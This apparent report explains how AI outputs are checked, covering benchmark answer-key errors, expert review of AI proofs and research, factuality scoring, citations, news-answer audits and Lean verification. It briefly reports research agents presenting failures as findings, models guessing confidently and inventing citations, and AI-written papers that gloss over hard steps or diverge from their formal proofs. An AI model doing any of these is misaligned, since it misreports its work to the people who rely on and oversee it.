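A computer can run code against tests, and it can check a formal proof, which is written so that a program can verify every step. Either check is quick once someone has written the tests or the proof, but it covers only what they wrote, and some coding tests reject correct programs. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported on ten mathematical results from OpenAI's Astra model that came with formal statements. A mathematician still had to confirm that each statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered. This division of work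 suits people who want humans to supervise and step in, because a person can read one statement carefully while a computer checks the long proof.

Taking the majority answer from several models is also cheap and needs no outside source. But models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the majority less reliable. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 99.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't show which model was right.

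Comparing answers from different models may not become a more reliable check as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong. Disagreement is more useful than agreement because it shows that at least one answer is wrong, so a person should check them.

### When the answer key is wrong

Developers usually measure a system's accuracy against an answer key, and the key has errors of its own. For yes/no questions the effect is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of questions that the system answers correctly and e the share of the key's answers that are wrong, and assume that the two kinds of error are independent. The system gets a point when it and the key are both right. It also gets a point when both are wrong, because with only two possible answers they must then agree. So

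measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

On yes-or-no questions, a system that is 95% accurate scores 86% against an answer key that is 10% wrong, if its errors are independent of the key's. One that is 85% accurate scores 78%, so the ten-point gap between them shrinks to eight. A perfect system scores 90%. If a system scores well above 90%, its errors probably aren't independent of the key's, perhaps because it learned from the same flawed source. When a question has many possible answers, the system and the key rarely give the same wrong answer, so the score is close to the system's accuracy multiplied by the key's.

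Small error rates may do little damage. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the answers in ten popular test sets were wrong, and found that correcting them didn't change how models ranked.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, turned out to have many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a program marks the answers. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that by 12 June Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed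 another 12, or 42% in total.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". If every error had made the answer key wrong, a perfect solver could have scored only 58%. After the correction, all the scores rose, but the models' rankings stayed much the same. The old scores would therefore have worked about as well for choosing the best model, but they were too low for judging whether a model was good enough to work alone.

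Physicists found similar faults in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty members and graduate researchers audited six benchmarks and traced each apparent mistake to the model, the grader, or a flaw in the question or answer key. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, they attributed only four of 152 apparent mistakes to the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key gave √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit.

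After correction, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on PHYBench, the benchmark with the rope problem, rose from 26.5% of 100 questions to 90.2% of the 87 that remained, so the number of right answers roughly tripled. On HLE-Physics its score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116, but the number of right answers fell from about 96 to about 91, so the increase comes from the smaller set of questions. Dropping flawed questions is reasonable, but on these two benchmarks and two of the others, the auditors examined only questions that the model had failed. They didn't look for wrong answers that had been marked right because the key was wrong, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

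An answer key can also contain more than the question asked for. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI rater compared AI-written proofs of Euclid's propositions with the proofs in Thomas Heath's edition. It marked three proofs as incomplete because they left out cube numbers, which Heath covers, although the propositions as stated concern only squares. Two experts reversed those three verdicts and confirmed the other 26 errors.

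### When experts are the only standard

Mathematicians write most research proofs in ordinary prose, so other mathematicians have to check them by reading. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved without yet publishing the solutions. About 30 referees graded 39 AI solutions over two days. Two or three referees read each solution, with the system's name hidden. They separated small errors from large ones by asking whether another expert could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to review the fix. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system.

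The AI solutions tended to cover routine steps meticulously and gloss over the hardest ones, so careful-looking text was a poor sign of a sound proof. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost only $117 in computing, while some correct solutions were so strange that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Abouzaid told him that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The third batch, in October 2026, was designed to include the burden of reading an incorrect proof in the evaluation, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Scores ran from −1 to 1, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that one system declined five of the ten problems and got zero for each. Unlike on most tests, a bad proof could therefore score less than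 no proof.

Experts also need to agree on a grading standard. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two policies for marking proofs. The olympiad policy treats leaving out a difficult argument that the proof needs as a substantial error, even if the final answer is right. The policy for expert-level work can treat the same omission as minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it. The same proof could therefore pass under one policy and fail under the other without either marker making a mistake.

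A question in AI research usually has even less of an answer key, because two good papers can answer it differently. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect shifts in the data given to a model that works with tables. The agent received each question without the paper, and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

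The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data, then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa called the experiments in the personas paper "bizarre". Both reviewers complained that the important points were hard to find in the writing.

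The agents could also consult AI reviewers while they worked. The built-in reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the criticisms that the authors later made. But its verdict was mostly "weak reject", and it listed the worst faults alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, and these results don't show whether the AI reviewer would recognise a good paper.

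Two papers are a very small sample, although another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same faults. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, had already settled on their own answers, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Anonymous review would remove some of these biases, but its decisions can be inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

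The case for approval by a qualified person is strongest for research of this kind, because no easier standard exists. But a reviewer may need long experience with the questions to be qualified. Nguyen and Africa had worked on them for months, and a reviewer with a few hours might have missed the faults they found.

### Claims with no ground truth yet

A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, but people usually want to act on it before then. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a project that tests a program for spotting research topics early. The project can't score its predictions about 2028 until early 2029, when the medical index PubMed will cover all of 2028. In August 2026 it began sealing its predictions by recording a digital fingerprint of each file, which lets anyone detect a later change to the text. This went wrong at first because someone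 rebuilt a document after fingerprinting it, so the fingerprint matched no file and the project had to issue a new list.

Sealing a forecast prevents anyone from rewriting it later, but doesn't make it more reliable. If a research funder only collects the forecasts, the program can run unobserved until the results come in, because a wrong forecast does no harm if nobody acts on it. If the funder moves grants because of the forecasts, it is relying on a system with no record of accuracy. The grants would also spoil the later check, since a topic might grow because the forecast brought it funding. Green's approach fits this case best, because the funder can defend its reasons in advance even though it can't yet show that the program works.

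An experiment might show whether a new scientific hypothesis is true, but there may be no date by which anyone will know, and whether it is worth testing is a matter of judgement. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures. Srivastava told Moskowitz about a colleague who used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, one of which was really good. Nobody needs to approve such questions before the system writes them, because the only loss from the other 99 is the time spent reading them. A person is needed to choose which question deserves a year of work. Anthropic favours this kind of supervision, in which people focus on a few important decisions.

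Testing the hypothesis that a patient would do better on twice the dose can do immediate harm. In such a case, the Utah doctors' rule is the safest of the four, even though the doctor who approves the test also doesn't know whether the higher dose would help.

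## How factual statements in AI text are checked

A person could look up most factual statements in AI text in a few minutes each, but even a short text can contain dozens of them. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for short biographies, which averaged about 150 words and 35 separate facts. Paying people to check them cost $4 per biography. Researchers have since automated much of this work, and the automated checks are good at scoring a system but less good at identifying which sentence is wrong.

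### From a text to a score

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. A language model split each answer into short statements with one piece of information each, and people corrected the splits. Other people then marked each statement as irrelevant, supported by English Wikipedia, or not supported. The score of an answer y is

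f(y) = supported statements in y / all statements in y

and a system's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%.

The formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a statement, that every statement matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies roughly meet the first and third assumptions. The second is harder to accept, because it means a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong cause of death.

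Some sentences also contain nothing to check. Perplexity copied a critic's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman from Wikipedia as if it were a plain statement about his career. A checker can confirm that the critic wrote it, but not that Boseman's achievements were "heroic". Later methods therefore select the statements worth checking before searching for sources. They also restore the context a statement loses when it is separated from the surrounding text, for example by replacing the pronouns in "he won it twice" with the names of the person and the prize. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), the test set Factcheck-Bench scores these two steps separately from splitting, searching and judging, which shows where a checker goes wrong.

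A statement marked "not supported" isn't always false. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of Perplexity's unsupported statements. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Seven were missing from pages where the researchers expected to find them, such as a claim that an actor had given money to charity. Three were annotators' mistakes. Some theoretical work defines facts without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in a framework Kalai and Vempala proposed in 2024, a "fact" is any statement that belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

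To avoid the cost of human checkers, Min and colleagues used a program that retrieved passages from Wikipedia and prompted a language model to judge each statement true or false. For each AI system tested, the best version of the program came within two percentage points of the human score. But the score is the share of statements judged true, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out. Labelling InstructGPT's statements at random would give a score of about 50%, only 7.5 points from the human figure, but would not show which statements were false. When ChatGPT did the judging, most of its mistakes were false statements that it accepted, which are the worse kind if nobody reviews the results.

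A system can also raise its FActScore by writing less. A biography with three safe facts scores 100%. Wei and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. A language model splits the answer, rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, searches Google and decides whether the results support it. The score, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, combines precision with recall. Let S be the number of supported facts, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported facts that a reader would want:

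P = S / (S + N)

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported facts has a precision of 0.8. If the reader wants 64 facts (K = 64), its recall is 0.625 and it scores 0.70. If the reader wants 178, the same answer scores 0.35. *HalluLens* quotes results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in those results, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64.

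The source used for checking also affects the results. *FactAlign* (2024) reran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google. Its counts of supported facts correlated closely with SAFE's (0.93), but its counts of unsupported facts less so (0.82). The paper describes the change as having very little effect, which is fair for ranking models, but the unsupported facts are the ones that matter to a reader.

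Newer benchmarks keep this design. *OpenFActScore* (2025) has the same two steps, splitting and validating, and the same three assumptions. *HalluLens* distinguishes claims that are inconsistent with current information from claims that are inconsistent with what the model learned. Its long-form test checks for the second kind using a fixed set of reference texts. An answer that names last year's prime minister as the current one could pass that test and fail a check against a live search.

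### What splitting loses

A false sentence can get a perfect FActScore if the checker splits it into claims that are each true. For example, a checker might split "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911." Both claims are true, because she shared the physics prize in 1903 and won the chemistry prize in 1911.

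The sentence is true only if one prize was both for physics and awarded in 1911. Splitting the sentence kept all the details but lost the connection between them, so the fragments can be true of two different prizes.

A better split would include "The Nobel Prize that Marie Curie won in 1911 was for physics", which can be refuted with any encyclopedia. But somebody has to foresee which details belong together, and a fragment that keeps all of them together is the same as the original sentence. *ElementCheck* cites two earlier studies which found that the size of the fragments and how faithfully they reflect the original affect the verdicts.

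*DeepFact* (2026) avoids the problem by checking whole sentences in deep research reports, the long syntheses that AI agents write after searching many sources. A checker reads each sentence in the context of the report and labels it supported, inconclusive or contradictory. A sentence fails if any part of it fails, so the Curie sentence would fail, provided the checker doesn't look up its two halves separately. The drawback is that a sentence with one wrong date fails just like one that is wrong throughout. Min and colleagues split sentences for this reason, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

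*ElementCheck* keeps each sentence whole and checks the factual elements within it. In the Curie example, these might be the person, the prize, the field and the year. Checking in this much detail takes more computing and time, and the number of elements grows quickly in a long text.

The Curie problem may hardly matter to a developer comparing two models, because it probably raises both scores. It matters much more to an organisation that wants to publish AI text without anyone reading it whenever every fragment passes the check.

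### Why a citation is not a check

AI search tools attach sources to their answers, but a link doesn't mean that somebody has checked the sentence. Nobody has unless the reader opens the source, and the citation can fail in several ways.

A source cited in AI text may not exist, and lawyers have filed such invented citations in court. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which is plausible for his field but wrong, and the other two gave different wrong titles. Their earlier theorem, about facts that appear only once in the training text, doesn't explain such errors very well, because publications tend to be mentioned in many places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026),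 a later version of the 2025 work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does.

A cited source may exist but not contain the claim. In biographies that Perplexity generated in 2023, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6% of the unsupported ones, so citations did not help readers tell which sentences were supported. The shares may be different now, but the test is easy to repeat on any current product.

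The source may also be wrong. One of Perplexity's errors was the claim that the film *Kick* had won its director several awards for a debut. Wikipedia's text contained the same claim, but the news article it cited didn't support it, and a table in Wikipedia listed only one award. Someone who followed Perplexity's link to Wikipedia would have found the claim there and stopped checking.

Commercial arrangements may also affect which sources AI systems cite. City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* reports on a study by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank. In the study, ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers to news questions and never cited the BBC, while Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5% of answers. The Guardian has licensing agreements with some AI companies, and the BBC has threatened legal action against one. The study didn't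 measure accuracy, but it is another reason not to assume that a cited source is the best one available.

### What journalists found in AI news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of these faults in ordinary use, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Broadcasters from 22 organizations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. One question, according to the German broadcaster DW, was "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" Journalists then judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

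They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. 31% had serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major errors of accuracy, including outdated information. These figures overlap because an answer could have both. The 45% includes sourcing faults as well as errors of accuracy, though it is often quoted as if nearly half of the answers were false.

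Gemini did much worse than the other three assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* attributes most of the gap to sourcing. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had them in under 25%.

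Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the audit, describes some of the answers. Copilot gave wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it left out the May 2025 vote. Gemini's answer contradicted the fact that two Boeing astronauts had been stranded on the International Space Station. Perplexity's answer included the false claim that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had published nothing about accusations that Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute. Journalists also found invented links and false quotations.

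Claim-by-claim checking would not reliably catch these errors. An outdated election result would pass if the checker retrieved an old page. Refuting the claim about RTP requires searching RTP's own archive, because a general search that finds nothing would seem to confirm it. The journalists could see the mistake at once because they knew their own output. They also had an interest in the result, since their employers want more control over how AI companies use their work, but the examples are specific enough for others to verify.

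The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025. Security Management reports that on a comparable set of BBC questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026 it was still quoting the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so they are probably the latest from this audit. The assistants have changed a good deal since they were tested, but more people now depend on them. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

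### Why models guess

The assistant could have avoided the harm from many of these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score of guessing is then

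p − L(1 − p)

which is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering at a penalty of 1, and loses 0.6 at a penalty of 3.

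Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, so a developer who chooses a model by accuracy alone may choose the less trustworthy one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

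Kalai and colleagues propose that tests keep their questions but state the penalty for errors in the instructions, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. In their 2026 experiment, Grok 4 scored 0.02 on SimpleQA with an unannounced penalty of 1, and 0.22 when the scoring was included in the question. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models could therefore decline to answer more often than they normally did.

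This makes the incentive to guess plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the tests cause. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and a company that wants a more cautious model can reward caution in its own training, however public leaderboards score answers. The argument also covers only errors where the model has some sign that its answer may be wrong. An assistant that finds last year's election result instead of the current one may have no such sign. Web search reduces errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that the incentive remains whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

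### Which claims to check first

A model can flag its own doubtful claims for readers who can't check everything. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Models are often well calibrated after the first stage of training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at that stage, but less so after the later training that turned it into an assistant.

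In the 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested something close to this on four leading models of 2025, telling each model the scoring and letting it decide when to answer. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. These scores also mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The experiment measured decisions to answer rather than stated percentages, but it is a good reason to discount a model's "I'm 90% sure". The toolkit that the BBC/EBU team published with the news audit lists an over-confident tone among the faults to look for.

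Asking a model twice works better. In the same experiment, a model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Kalai and colleagues published each model's accuracy and its score with one point deducted per error. Subtracting that score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, and the remaining responses are abstentions. The rounded figures are as follows.

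| Model | One answer: right | Wrong | Abstained | Two consistent answers: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

For the first three models, the procedure removed about two-thirds of the errors. For Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained on a third of the questions, it removed only one-third. The procedure also withheld some correct answers, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would have no reason to use it.

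A reader can use the same signal without losing those answers, by looking up the claims on which two attempts differ. But two attempts can also agree on a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, about 13% of consistent answers were wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president, so the error rates for everyday questions should be lower.

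Asking a model the same question more than once helps expose invented details, because a model that makes up a birthday tends to make up a different one next time. It helps less when the same cause produces the same mistake each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, though the right answer is 1. Because it gave only two different answers, two attempts would often match even though both were wrong.

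In the 2023 biographies, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Perplexity's score also dropped for obscure people, even though it could search. All three systems made more errors towards the end of an answer. Someone with time to look up only five of the 35 facts in a biography might start with the facts that change when they ask the model again, then check the later details, especially if little has been written about the person. They would still need to look up a drug allergy, even if the model had given the same answer twice.

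## Code and proofs that a program can check

Someone looking for the prime factors of 8051 by trying each prime in turn needs 23 divisions to reach 83. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess. For suitable numbers with many hundreds of digits, no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time on today's computers, but a phone can still multiply two proposed factors almost instantly. When answers can be checked this easily, nobody has to watch the system that produces them.

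This works because a pair of factors is enough to settle the question. A long report contains nothing comparable, so a person has to open its sources, repeat its calculations and look for what it left out, which can take about as long as writing it. A business plan is even harder to check. Its success depends on customers and competitors who haven't acted yet, and nobody can show that it is the best plan without working out the alternatives, which was also the problem for the traveller who wanted the lowest fare.

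A reader checks a proof by following each step, but some proofs have too many steps for that. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes one such proof, Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. It combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at a leading journal couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

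### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Mathematicians widely use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as a program that produces a value of that type. In programming, a type describes what kind of thing a value is, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and many languages reject a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean checks a proof in a similar way, by checking that the type of the value it produces matches the statement.

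For example, the sum of two even numbers is even. A number n is even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k. If a = r + r and b = s + s, then a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), so a + b is even, with k = r + s. In Lean, the proof is a program that takes r and s and returns r + s, along with a proof that the equation holds.

A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof against a fixed set of rules. Other programs, including AI systems, can search for the steps by any method, because the kernel rejects a step that doesn't follow. The user therefore has to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, but not the much larger system that found the proof.

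The kernel can't check whether the statement proved is the one the user meant. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions and assumptions behind it. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file defined "prime" as "odd" by mistake, Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of the misstated conjecture, because any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1.

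Some bad assumptions are easy to find. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof, and a program can list both. Contradictory conditions are harder to notice. For example, "every odd number divisible by four is prime" is a valid theorem, because no such numbers exist.

On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, people review each new problem before it joins the benchmark, and a program verifies the solutions.

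### When the proof and the paper differ

An AI system often writes an ordinary paper as well as a Lean proof, and the paper's argument may be wrong even if Lean accepts the proof, though readers may assume otherwise. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their faulty proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have thought that the original argument was sound.

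In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours.

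Bastounis and his co-authors compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they didn't match. One estimate in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantively different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has strong support, but referees still need to check the paper.

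The paper matters because mathematicians want to learn from a proof as well as know that the theorem is true. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said that people had found it very difficult to understand anything from the 166-page manuscript, although mathematicians believed it was technically correct.

Bastounis and his co-authors also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because ordinary mathematical writing can be ambiguous in ways that are arbitrarily hard to resolve. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent someone from comparing one paper with its code, as they did themselves.

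### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts contained claimed solutions to questions that specialists had worked on for decades.

Most of the main results had no Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 solved problems (34%) came with formal code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) put the share at about 42% of the main results after the first corrections. OpenAI may have added proofs between the two reports, or the two counts may use different units.

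OpenAI said that the results were at different stages of verification and that some without Lean proofs could contain errors. It promised quick fixes, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI would record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public. OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" rather than polished papers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

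The first corrections came within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A proof assistant such as Lean catches sign errors, which a tired reader can miss. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the problems to an internal audit at OpenAI, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

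Three withdrawals out of 722 papers don't give an error rate, because most of the papers had few readers. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of them had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs without Lean versions would have errors, possibly serious ones.

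Unclear writing also slows the checking. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about the papers he looked at and thought they cited other people's work better.

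The independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Press reports up to the end of November describe expectations, complaints and spot checks, but no systematic outside review. The Lean proofs are therefore still the best evidence for the results that have them, and the other results should count as claims until specialists have read them.

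Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been only a small burden on the company, and mathematicians could have started with results whose logic a computer had already checked. OpenAI had done this with its ten results in August, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

But experts criticized that release too, telling Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Lean can't detect uncredited ideas because it only checks whether a conclusion follows.

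### Tests that reject correct code

Programmers rarely write formal proofs about ordinary software. They write tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test for a shop's discount function might check that 20% off $100 gives $80. A function that always returns $80 would pass this test. A correct function might fail if the test called it by a name that nobody had told the programmer to use. Tests can accept bad work and reject good work, so they have a catch rate and a false alarm rate, as human reviewers do.

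SWE-bench, a widely used measure of AI coding ability, depends entirely on such tests. Each problem comes from a real fault or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it, but not the tests. Its fix must pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking tests that the old code passed. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 for a cleaner version called SWE-bench Verified.

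In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many of the remaining tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the model had not been asked to write. In one case, a human fix had resolved three issues and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one.

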